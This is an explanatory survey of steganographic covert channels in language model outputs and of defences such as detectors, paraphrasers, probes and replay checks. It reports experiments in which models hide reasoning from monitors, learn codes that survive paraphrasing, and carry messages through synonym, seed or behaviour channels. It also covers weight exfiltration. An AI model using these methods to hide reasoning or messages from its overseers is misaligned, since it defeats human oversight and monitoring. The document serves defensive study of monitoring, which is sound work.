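# Covert channels in language model outputs: how to detect and disrupt them, and who should deploy the defences

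## What a covert channel in model output is, and what a defender can do about it

A covert channel passes information through a medium that was not designed to carry it, without being noticed by those who monitor the medium. The responses of a large language model can serve as one. An ordinary-looking answer to a question about tax law may contain a password hidden in its choice of words, in characters that the screen does not display, or in its reasoning steps. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that nobody suspects it is there, whereas encryption scrambles a message without hiding its existence. The hidden message is called the payload, and its size is measured in bits.

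People hid messages long before computers. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson mentions a warning of Xerxes' plans that reached the Greeks hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. The practice also has defensive uses. Anderson says Margaret Thatcher grew so irritated with leaks in the 1980s that she had word processors encode each minister's identity in the spacing between words.

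### How a model picks a word, and where the spare room is

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, set out what happens next. A formula turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

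p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Many systems then discard the least likely tokens.

The software then picks one of the remaining tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities. One common method lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a number between 0 and 1, and outputs the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. The software adds this token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special end token. The random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking values. The same model with the same prompt and the same seed should therefore write the same response, apart from small hardware effects.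 This process runs on an inference server, the machine that holds the model's weights (its learned parameters).

A language model sometimes has almost no choice about the next word. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, give the example of a sentence about the 44th American president that has just reached "Barack", where the model is almost certain to write "Obama" next. Most positions in ordinary prose allow more choice, and Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, trace the vulnerability to this freedom. For a given prompt, a model has many likely and sensible continuations, and whoever steers the choice among them can use it to carry information.

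Suppose the sender and the receiver have agreed that "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1. Each place in a text where either word would fit can then carry one bit. Ten such places can encode any one of 2^10, or 1,024, messages, which is enough for a person's two initials because there are only 676 possible pairs of letters. In *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, Zamir (2024) used a subtler method to hide a user's initials, in ten bits, in an email meant to be sent anonymously. Llama 2, a model from Meta that anyone can download, wrote the email, which urged a professor to set an easy exam.

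Entropy measures how much room a response has for hidden data. For a single choice, it is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each available token. Two equally likely words give one bit, two words with probabilities of 75% and 25% give 0.81 bits, and a certain word gives none. Zamir explains that a sender who wants to stay undetectable cannot hide more than the entropy of the response, and so cannot hide anything if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Rinberg and colleagues note that existing schemes can come close to this limit when the text reaches the receiver unchanged.

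### The prisoners and the warden

Researchers usually describe the contest between sender and watcher with a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in cells far apart want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other only if his agents carry the letters and he can read everything in them. He also hopes to fool the prisoners with forged letters, so they insist on adding a code that proves who wrote each one.

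The prisoners can hide messages in that code. As Simmons later explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, they do this by using some of the authentication bits for a covert channel, which weakens protection against forgery but leaves the visible message unchanged. Detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. The practical concern behind the story was arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles without revealing their location, and each side had to work out what else the other's equipment might secretly transmit.

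A passive warden reads the letters and decides whether to raise the alarm, while an active warden changes them. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens who shifted the hands of watches, deleted lovers' X's and reworded telegrams. Anderson describes one censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The censor did not have to know that the telegram contained a code. *Provably Secure Steganography* reports that censors often deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random. For language models, a detector that flags suspicious responses is a passive warden, and a paraphraser, a second model that rewords each response, is an active one.

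### What a passive warden can and cannot detect

In the two-synonym example, the model might normally write "big" three times out of four and "large" the rest of the time. If the sender encrypts the payload first, it has about as many zeros as ones, so the simple code makes "large" appear about half the time. This is hard to notice over ten choices, because clean text would contain five or more instances of "large" about 8% of the time. Over a hundred choices, the warden expects about 25 instances of "large" and finds about 50, a difference that chance does not explain.

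Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, made this comparison into a definition of security. The cover distribution, P_C, is the range of outputs, with their probabilities, that a system would produce if it hid nothing. P_S is the same thing for outputs that hide a message. Relative entropy measures how far apart they are:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

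A scheme is ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. The simple synonym code has a D of 0.19 bits per choice. These amounts add up over independent choices, so the code is easier for the warden to detect in a long text or across many short ones.

The warden can fail by missing a hidden message or by accusing someone innocent. Cachin proved that if a warden never makes a false accusation, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^−ε. When ε is 0.1, at least 93% of hidden messages get through. A warden who tolerates some false alarms can catch more, but when hidden messages are rare, the false alarms can far outnumber the messages caught. If one response in 10,000 carries a payload, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean responses produces about a hundred false alarms for every hidden message it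 catches, even if it never misses one.

For a long time, perfect security was almost out of reach for real schemes, because the known constructions worked only for special cover distributions such as uniformly random bits. Cachin pointed out that such a case proves little, because although random bits can hide an encrypted message perfectly, no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) removed the restriction. Its central tool is a coupling, which pairs up two sets of possibilities so that each keeps its own probabilities. In the synonym example, the sender could take the encrypted payload two bits at a time, which gives four equally likely values. The values 00, 01 and 10 all produce "big", and 11 produces "large", so "large" appears one time in four, as it does in clean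 text. A receiver who reads "large" knows the value was 11. A receiver who reads "big" can rule out 11, and later choices in the text settle which of the other three it was. Each such choice carries 0.81 bits on average, compared with a full bit in the simple code, but the word frequencies no longer reveal anything.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, and that the couplings with the lowest joint entropy carry the most information. They then hid random 80-bit strings in the output of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), a speech model and an image model. The measured divergence from clean output was about the size of the computer's rounding error, while the earlier methods they compared generally diverged by many orders of magnitude more. But encoding was slow, taking roughly ten times as long as running the model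 in the most efficient setting. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes that slowness, along with some errors in the recovered bits, as an obstacle to practical use.

Other methods offer nearly the same guarantee. Hopper and colleagues required only that no feasible computation can tell the distributions apart, rather than that they be identical. They proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography already relies on them. Zamir's method meets a similar standard, and its receiver needs only a secret key and the response, not the prompt.

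In the channel that Mächtle and colleagues found, the sender puts the payload in the seed and lets standard software generate the text, so no special encoder is needed. The receiver, who has the same model, tries all 4.3 billion seeds and keeps the one that fits the text. With a shared prompt and 300 tokens of text, this took under 35 seconds on one graphics processor and recovered the seed in up to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of text. The payload is only 32 bits per response, regardless of length, but the sender does not change the model, the sampling code or the output probabilities.

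A defender who sees only the text cannot detect a sender of this quality, even with a better classifier, because responses with and without a hidden message come from the same distribution. It is less clear how often a defender will face such a sender. The proof by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assumes that the sender knows the cover distribution exactly, which they say is often unrealistic. Cruder senders do leave traces. One filter measures perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a reference model, and flags the outliers. Rinberg and colleagues regard filters like this as a low-cost first defence that a capable attacker can get past by keeping the perplexity natural. If a detector flags nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the text contains no hidden message.

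### What is left for the defender to do

The guarantees above concern an observer who sees the text and leaves it alone. A defender can drop either half of that.

One option is to alter the text. If the payload is encoded in the choice between "big" and "large", a paraphraser erases it by choosing again. Undetectable schemes tend to be vulnerable to such changes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that the text arrives unaltered, the scheme of Mächtle and colleagues requires the exact text the model produced, and Zamir acknowledges that the encoding is not very robust to edits. Dimgba and Williams (2026) make the general point in *StegoGuard-LM* that proving a scheme undetectable does not show that it can withstand rewriting.

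Rewriting also has limits. Anderson argued that a warden can remove a channel completely only if the hidden content can be cleanly separated from the visible content. Otherwise, the warden can only reduce the number of hidden bits. A payload encoded in a text's meaning, such as in which of two true facts it mentions, should survive any faithful paraphrase. Hopper and colleagues proved that some schemes withstand a warden with limited power to alter messages. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to measure how much a paraphraser removes in practice.

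A defender with access to the model can examine its internal activations. Westphal and colleagues trained models to leak secrets from their prompts, then fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to the activations. In the later layers, the probes recovered the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy from the leaking models than from the originals. Probes can only work when the model itself hides the payload. A payload in the seed never passes through the weights, so a probe could not detect it.

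Replaying the computation partly closes that gap. Given the prompt, the weights and the seed, a trusted second machine can compute which token should have come next and compare it with the one the server sent. This can expose even a perfectly secure scheme, because the sender has to replace the agreed random numbers with the payload. But if the server picks the seed, a channel like the one Mächtle and colleagues describe would pass the check, since the text is exactly what that seed produces.

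The last option is to watch what the receiver does. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed for reasoning traces, the written steps that a model produces before its answer. Nobody has a cover distribution for these traces, because collecting innocent examples would require already knowing which traces are innocent. The method instead compares how much a trace helps the suspected receiver at a task with how much it helps a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. If the receiver gains more, the trace contains something that the trusted agent could not read. The defender must be able to observe the receiver's behaviour, so a developer can use the method to test its own model, but a company whose stolen data ends up on a stranger's computer cannot use it.

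### Who might send, and who could defend

A covert channel has a sender, so it is a different problem from an accidental leak, such as an eavesdropper guessing the topic of an encrypted chat from the sizes of its data packets. Senders differ in how much of the process they control.

An attacker who has taken over an inference server controls the sampling, and so can use the strongest covert-channel schemes. The hidden data may be the model's own weights. The operator cannot simply shut the channel, because the responses that carry the hidden data are also the product. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that traffic in and out of a provider's data centres often reaches hundreds of gigabytes a day.

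An attacker who trains a model to leak secrets loses control of it once it is released, so the hiding has to happen through the probabilities the model learned. Westphal and colleagues consider an institution that runs such a model on an isolated network, gives it confidential material and publishes what it writes. The attacker then extracts the secrets from the published text. A shift in the output statistics is weak evidence that a model was trained to leak, because any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) shifts them.

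An attacker who steers an application from outside has fewer options. They plant instructions in a web page or document that the application will read, to try to get the model to send data out in its response, for example in a link or in invisible characters.

Finally, a model might hide information without being told to, for instance to keep its reasoning from a monitor. The sender and receiver may then be the same model at earlier and later points in one trace. Anwar and colleagues describe early signs of this capability in current models, but that is far from evidence that models use it against their developers. Such a model would not normally control the random draw or know the seed, so it probably could not use the perfectly secure schemes as their inventors describe them.

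On the defending side, six parties have some part of the access that these methods need:

- the developer, which has the weights, the training process and the full reasoning traces;
- the operator of the inference servers, which can fix the seeds, keep logs and run a second machine for checking;
- the model hub, a site that distributes models for download and can examine the files before others fetch them;
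- the application provider, whose software stands between the model and the user and can rewrite text, strip characters or block links;
- the organisation using the model, which knows what confidential material goes in and decides what it publishes;
- a standards body, which handles no traffic but can specify formats and tests for the others to adopt.

One organisation may fill several of these roles. A laboratory that serves its own model through its own chat application is the developer, operator and application provider. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers is the operator and user, and has to trust the developer's training.

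## Rewriting every output: the 2023 paraphrasing experiment and its later tests

The simplest way to use a paraphraser is to have it reword every response before anyone else reads it. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) reports the experiment that made this the standard defence. Roger and Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were concerned about encoded reasoning, in which a model hides steps of its thinking in text that appears to say something else.

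The researchers first showed that such hiding could help a model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's own views. The user's biography gave a birth year, an age at the time of a presidential election, and whether the user liked the winner, so the model had to work out the election year to infer those views. When it had to answer immediately, it matched the user 54% of the time. The researchers then taught it to begin with one of 18 bland opening sentences, each standing for one election year, and the figure rose to 80%. Starting with a randomly chosen sentence did not help, so the model was using the encoded year to work out its answer. However, the researchers had devised the code themselves, and in two of six training runs the model did not learn to use it accurately.

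### Measuring what gets through

The models of 2023 showed no sign of encoded reasoning on maths and logic problems, so Roger and Greenblatt built the strongest senders and receivers they could, using programs that could call language models any number of times. If these programs were at least as good at passing hidden information as a model alone, the amount that got past the paraphraser would be an upper limit on how much a model could hide.

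In each trial, the encoder received a question and a random string of bits, and wrote an answer with the bits hidden in it. The paraphraser reworded the answer. The decoder, which had the scheme and the question, then tried to recover the string. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers before and after rewording, to check whether the defence made them worse.

Two of the six schemes were based on watermarking, which marks generated text by making some tokens slightly more likely. These ran on Llama 2 because they need access to the token probabilities. The other four prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 to put the message in a feature of the answer, such as its opening sentence or an invented acronym, or to choose its own hiding place. The questions were 256 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 maths word problems from AQUA-RAT.

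To turn successes into bits, Roger and Greenblatt assumed that an n-bit message either arrives intact, which happens a fraction f of the time, or arrives completely scrambled. The capacity is then

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1) / (1 − f)]

A 30-bit message that arrives one time in twenty counts as about 1.2 bits per answer.

Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits in each answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterwards, the figure was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that had damaged the answers most got more than one bit through. Llama 2's answers contained roughly 600 bits of entropy per kilobyte, so the paraphraser left about half a percent of the capacity available to a perfect sender. At 3 bits per kilobyte, sending a person's two initials (ten bits) would take more than 3 kilobytes of text, or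 around 550 words.

This result depended on two conditions. The better of the two paraphrasers was given the user's question and kept only what was relevant to answering it, which removed messages hidden in stray remarks. A separate check penalised answers that looked odd. This check was needed because even a blatant message, which can be long, sometimes survives paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt estimate that if the paraphraser and the intended reader each independently detect an n-bit message with probability q, about nq(1 − q) bits get through. For 30 bits and a q of 90%, that is 2.7 bits. One version of the acronym scheme avoided the penalty by giving an ordinary answer whenever its text looked suspicious, and it still got about 2 bits through.

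Later work supports the basic finding for messages hidden in word choice. Dimgba and Williams, for example, found that rewriting every response stopped 103 of 104 messages hidden in synonyms.

The reliability of the ceiling still depends on the decoders used to measure it, because one receiver may be able to read a message that another cannot. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 158 texts, each containing a hidden message and none paraphrased. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Across a larger set of 7,200 texts, a checking program could reconstruct 168 messages that the decoders had missed. Anyone who tested a paraphraser with only the weakest of these models would have concluded that paraphrasing had destroyed messages that were still there.

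Whether 3 bits per kilobyte is low enough also depends on the volume of text. At that rate a single reasoning trace can carry very little hidden data, but every 100 gigabytes of text that a large provider sends out could carry 37.5 megabytes. That is enough for a lot of passwords but only a tiny part of a large model's weights.

### Why the paraphraser should be a weaker model

A paraphraser is instructed to preserve meaning, so one that can read the hidden message may keep it in the new wording. It may also pass the message on deliberately if it shares the sender's aims. Roger and Greenblatt therefore call for a paraphraser too weak to read and keep the hidden information. In most of their tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote GPT-4's text.

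On the maths problems, rewrites by the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage. They also scored better than reasoning that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from scratch with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. Rewording a good argument is easier than producing one, but Roger and Greenblatt warn that rewrites may stop preserving quality this well if the best models pull far ahead of the best model that is unable to hide messages.

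Even a weak paraphraser can be unsafe, because it can add traces of its own preferences to the text. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They discarded every paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning and fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest. That copy chose dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins had nearly the same effect. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals in the study, and the paraphraser and the fine-tuned copy were the same model, so it is unclear how far the result generalises. It matters mainly to developers who train new models on paraphrased text. They need to know where the paraphraser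 came from, since reading its output would not reveal the problem.

### Senders that learn with the paraphraser in place

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the developer would freeze the sender's weights first and then train a paraphraser against it, so they left out schemes that exploit patterns in how a particular paraphraser rewrites text. A sender that can adapt to the paraphraser is harder to defend against.

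*Steganography in Large Language Models* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of pressure with two forms of reinforcement learning, one that updates the model's weights and one that works through the text in its prompt. It found that hidden communication can arise indirectly from optimisation, without anyone designing a code, and can survive both a monitor reading the messages and a paraphraser rewriting them. This shows that survival is possible, but not that it is likely in ordinary training.

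Agents can adapt to paraphrasing without weight updates. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing cut the accuracy of an established channel between agents from 98.8% to 45%. But three pairs of agents whose messages were paraphrased from the start still reached 75% to 87.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

A developer must therefore decide when to use the paraphraser. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), using it during training encourages the model to keep its reasoning readable, because performance suffers when the paraphraser garbles reasoning it cannot interpret. But it also gives the model a chance to learn codes that survive paraphrasing. One proposal is to train without the paraphraser and use it only after release. If performance holds up, that is some evidence that the model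 was not relying on hidden content. Another proposal is to train with one paraphraser and deploy a very different one, in the hope that a code fitted to the first will fail against the second.

### What a faithful paraphrase keeps

A sender can also evade the paraphraser without practice, by encoding the message in content that a faithful rewrite must preserve. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, hid bits in the kind of reasoning used in each step of a trace. In their main test, a step encoded 1 if it included a warning about how the approach might fail, and 0 otherwise. A paraphraser can reword the warning but can't remove it without changing the step's meaning.

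The tests used four open-weight models on the 500 maths problems in MATH-500 and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Each model first wrote its reasoning normally, then divided it into steps and rewrote the steps to carry random bits. With one bit per step, a reasoning trace held about 4.4 to 6.4 bits on average. For comparison, the same models hid bits in set phrases such as "let's check". A model working only from the rewritten reasoning reached the right answer as often as one working from the original, to within about 1%.

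The table shows how often the receiver recovered the whole message after paraphrasing. The last column is for a paraphraser that was told which behaviour to remove.

| Model | MATH-500: behaviour | MATH-500: phrases | GPQA: behaviour | GPQA: phrases | GPQA: behaviour, informed paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53.6% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 89.9% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.6% | 77.8% | 89.4% | 84.8% | – |
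| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30.4% | 11.6% | 91.9% | 82.3% | 20.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 66.4% | 43.4% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 19.7% |

In every case, messages encoded in reasoning behaviour survived more often than messages encoded in set phrases. The set-phrase messages also survived surprisingly often, with at least 76% intact on GPQA, even though paraphrasing should work best against this kind of channel. Two features of the experiment probably contributed. The same model acted as sender, paraphraser and receiver, an arrangement Roger and Greenblatt advise against. A phrase like "let's check" also has a meaning of its own, so the receiver can still infer from a faithful rewrite, such as "we should verify this", that a check took place.

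Recovery depended much more on the choice of paraphraser than on the receiver. When Zhou and May used MiMo to rewrite the other models' traces on MATH-500, recovery rose by 28.6 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 38.2 for DeepSeek. Defenders should not expect a result measured with one paraphraser and one model to hold for another pair.

Anwar and colleagues tested a wider range of ways to hide information. They trained a model to summarise loan applications while hiding the applicant's nationality in one of six ways: two in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the content, for instance by describing the same job history favourably or unfavourably. A receiver then used the summary to decide whether to accept the application. The data was artificial, and the correct decision depended on nationality, so the receiver scored 100% when the hidden signal got through. It would have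 scored only about 70% using the financial details alone.

They tried two paraphrasers. The mild one reworded the text while keeping its details and structure. It reduced the receiver's accuracy to chance for one of the two wording schemes, but accuracy stayed between 84% and 100% for the other five schemes. The aggressive one had instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure wherever a message might be hidden. Accuracy fell to between 38% and 74% for the formatting and wording schemes, but was 95% and 100% for the two content schemes.

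In general, a paraphraser removes messages hidden in features of the text it is free to change, but not in those it must preserve. Its instructions determine which features it can change. Allowing it to drop irrelevant remarks prevents messages from being hidden in them, and allowing it to change the layout does the same for messages hidden there. Neither helps when the message is in the content itself.

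### Targeting the carrier

A defender can deliberately change what the paraphraser preserves. Zhou and May gave their paraphraser a definition of the behaviour that carried the message and told it to flatten that behaviour while keeping the rest of the meaning. Exact recovery fell by 58 to 72 percentage points, a large improvement. The receiver still got 63% to 73% of the individual bits right, compared with 50% for guessing, so a sender who could repeat a message over many traces might still get it across. The test covered one behaviour, one set of questions and three of the four models.

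It also assumed that the defender knew the carrier. In practice the defender would have to guess, and the sender could switch to another. But the sender may have fewer good alternatives than it seems. Warning of possible failure was the strongest of the four behaviours that Zhou and May tried. With MiMo on GPQA, an ordinary paraphraser already cut recovery to 33% when the carrier was a check at the end of a step, and to 16% when it was the naming of a constraint. A defender could try flattening several likely behaviours at once, but this would remove more of the reasoning, including warnings that an approach may be wrong, which are among the more useful things a human reviewer can find in a trace.

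Anwar and colleagues found a way to avoid guessing, at least in a toy problem. A model had learned to track a series of coin flips using code words for heads and tails. They trained a small paraphraser, rewarding it for closing the gap between what that model and a trusted outsider could get from the trace, and penalizing it if the rewrite changed the model's answer. The paraphraser could not simply delete the hidden content, so it learned to rewrite the trace in a form the outsider could also use, which nearly eliminated the gap. Like their detection method, this requires access to the suspected receiver. It is unclear whether it would work on a subtler code or a harder task.

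Preventing a model from writing out its reasoning would close the channel completely. When Zhou and May told three of the models to answer without writing any reasoning, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on GPQA and by 28 to 43 on MATH-500. Few developers would accept that loss for general use. Letting the model write the trace but hiding it from outsiders sacrifices much less accuracy, but it does not stop a model from using the trace to pass messages to itself.

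### Cost, delay and damage

At OpenAI's prices in October 2023, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the cost of a response. The delay was a bigger problem, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so paraphrasing made the user wait 50% longer. Prices and speeds have since changed, but the extra cost still depends on how much cheaper the paraphraser is than the main model, and the extra delay on how much faster it is. An application that shows text as the model writes it would also have to hold back each passage until the paraphraser had finished with it. In a long reasoning trace, where the defence may have to run at several points, the model would have to wait each time before continuing.

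Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing caused very little loss of quality on maths problems but lowered the judge's scores on general instructions by 8%. They expect worse results for poetry and editing, which depend on exact wording.

Paraphrasing aggressively enough to disrupt a hidden message also tends to distort the facts. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare summaries before and after paraphrasing, and it found damaged content in 3% of the mild rewrites and 16% of the aggressive ones. For example, $11,457 became "more than $11,000", twelve years became "a decade and a half", and annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount, a twelvefold error. When the summaries contained no hidden message, aggressive paraphrasing made a separate model more likely to accept applications it should have rejected, apparently because the rewrites lost details such as high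 expenses.

A better paraphraser may change the type of damage more than it reduces the amount. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examined repeated editing, a different but related task. Deletions accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage done by two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage done by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The Claude models mostly replaced correct content with wrong or distorted content, which, when plausible, is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

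Some text can hardly be reworded without damaging it. Quotations must stay verbatim to be accurate. Swapping two function calls may be harmless or may break the program, and Roger and Greenblatt point out that a weak paraphraser may lack the coding ability to tell which. They give the example of a large prime number chosen for a cryptographic system. A paraphraser may flag the choice of prime as a possible hidden message and still be unable to produce another one.

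An operator could exempt code, figures and quotations from rewriting, but any choices the sender makes within them would then reach the receiver unchanged. Roger and Greenblatt suggest limiting those choices by penalising a model for writing text that is needlessly hard to paraphrase. The model would have to take any prime numbers it needs from a common cryptographic library, use the standard textbook example of a concept, and follow coding rules that fix the order of interchangeable function calls. Such rules suit a company that controls what its own agents write, but would be harder to impose on a general-purpose assistant whose users ask for all kinds of text.

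These drawbacks affect every response, though nearly all of them carry no hidden message. An operator will be tempted to rewrite only those a detector flags, but then the paraphraser can stop only the hidden messages that the detector finds.

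## Rewriting only what a detector flags: the StegoGuard-LM test

Dimgba and Williams built a small system, StegoGuard-LM, to measure how much protection remains when a detector decides which responses to rewrite. They followed each hidden message from the sender, through the detector and rewriter, to the receiver. They also sent clean responses through the system and counted how many it changed. With the detector set to avoid false alarms, the system stopped almost none of the messages hidden in synonyms, even though separate tests would have shown the rewriter to be nearly perfect and the detector fairly good.

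### The pipeline and the test messages

The defence uses only the user's prompt and the finished response, so an application provider could run it without access to the main model. A scanner removes any invisible characters. A detector scores the wording, and if the score is above a threshold, a small model rewrites the response. Otherwise the text goes through unchanged.

The detector uses two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, to compute how probable each token of the response is. Ten of the detector's 17 features summarise these probabilities, such as their average, how much they vary from sentence to sentence, and how many tokens are unusually improbable. Another five compare the two models' probabilities. The remaining two estimate whether the response addresses the prompt and how close its meaning is to that of a paraphrase. Logistic regression combines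 the features into one weighted score. Gemma also rewrites what the detector flags.

For test material, Dimgba and Williams had two larger models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, write 160 short responses on ten topics, such as time management for graduate students. They then hid messages in copies of these responses through three channels. In the token-rank channel, the sender encodes one bit per token by choosing among the model's eight most likely next tokens according to their rank. In the synonym channel, the sender swaps words for agreed alternatives, such as "important" for "crucial". In the invisible-character channel, the sender adds characters that don't appear on screen. One 67-token response held 67 bits in the token-rank channel but only two in the synonym channel.

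Some responses had no word with a suitable synonym, so the main comparison uses the 104 that could carry a message in every channel. The clean originals and their message-carrying versions make 416 texts in total. Dimgba and Williams trained the detector on nine topics, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every topic. They tried two thresholds: a cautious one meant to flag about 1% of clean responses, and a sensitive one meant to best balance catching messages against avoiding false alarms.

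### What each setting stopped

All figures in the table are out of 104.

| | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-rank messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean responses altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Every column uses the same rewriter. It erased synonym messages almost every time it ran, but under the cautious setting it ran on only one of the 104, so a better rewriter would not have helped with the other 103. The cautious detector also flagged one of the 104 clean responses, the same rate as for responses with synonym messages.

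This is hard to see from the detector's overall score. Dimgba and Williams report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen response with a message scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.90 across all three channels combined, but 0.99 for token-rank messages, 0.73 for synonym messages and 1.00 for invisible characters.

The pooled score is the average of the three channels' scores, because each channel contributed the same number of texts and all three shared the same clean ones. It therefore depends on which channels the testers chose to include. Without the invisible characters, which a fixed rule catches every time, the same detector's pooled score would have been about 0.86. The cautious setting's overall catch rate of 50% is also an average, of 49%, 1% and 100%. A sensible sender would pick the one channel that the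 detector handles worst.

The difference between the channels comes from how much each one changes the text. A token-rank sender often has to skip the model's first choice, even where only one word makes sense. One such response contained "pro Crastination", "calenders" and "schedulING", which a human reader would also have noticed. The synonym version of the same response differed from the original by a single word. Training a detector on synonym messages barely helped, raising the AUROC to 0.74. This suggests that synonym messages leave little trace in these features, however the detector is trained.

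### False alarms when hidden messages are rare

In the test set, three quarters of the texts contained a message. Real traffic would presumably contain far fewer. Suppose that 100 responses in a million hide one, and that the cautious detector performs as it did in the test, catching 50% of messages and wrongly flagging 0.96% of clean responses:

- real alarms: 100 × 0.50 = 50
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.0096 ≈ 9,600

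The detector raises about 9,650 alarms, of which 50 are real, or roughly one in 190. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and message-carrying texts, the same detector would look excellent, because 98% of its alarms would be real. Dimgba and Williams cite a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on the same problem in computer intrusion detection.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews each one for five minutes, a million responses create about 800 hours of work, nearly all of it on false alarms. If an alarm only triggers an automatic rewrite, the defence alters just under 1% of clean responses, which many operators could accept. For them, the bigger problem is the 50 messages that get through, or about 99 if every sender uses synonyms.

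The false-positive rate is also uncertain. One false alarm among 104 clean responses is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 5%, or roughly 200 to 50,000 false alarms per million responses. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be around 0.005%. A tester would need some 60,000 clean responses without a false alarm to show with reasonable confidence that a detector's rate is that low.

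### The price of catching more

Lowering the threshold stopped 71 more synonym messages and altered 34 more clean responses. In the same million responses, with the 100 messages spread evenly over the three channels, the lower threshold would stop about 90 messages instead of 50. It would also rewrite about 336,000 clean responses instead of 9,600, which is about 8,000 more unnecessary rewrites for each additional message stopped.

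The detector still does better than picking responses at random. Rewriting a random third of all responses would stop about a third of the synonym messages, whereas the sensitive detector stopped 69% of them while altering a similar number of clean responses. Whether the detector is worth using depends on how much harm a rewrite does. An operator whose agents exchange routine status messages might as well rewrite everything. If users ask for code, quotations or exact figures, the operator may find that even the sensitive setting alters too many clean responses.

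Averages can understate the harm. In a follow-up test on 48 of the responses, the defence rewrote 16 clean ones. Dimgba and Williams compared each response with its original using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. The average similarity was 0.987 out of 1, but that includes the 32 responses that the defence left unchanged. The 16 rewritten responses averaged 0.960, and the lowest scored 0.924.

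Even these scores are weak evidence that individual facts were preserved, since a text with one wrong number can have almost the same embedding as the original. The same Gemma model both rewrote the texts and measured the results, and no human readers checked them. In one published example, the rewrite of a response on time management dropped the advice to balance academic work and personal life, and added advice to take breaks. That change is harmless, but a similar change in medical instructions could matter.

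### Senders who switch channels

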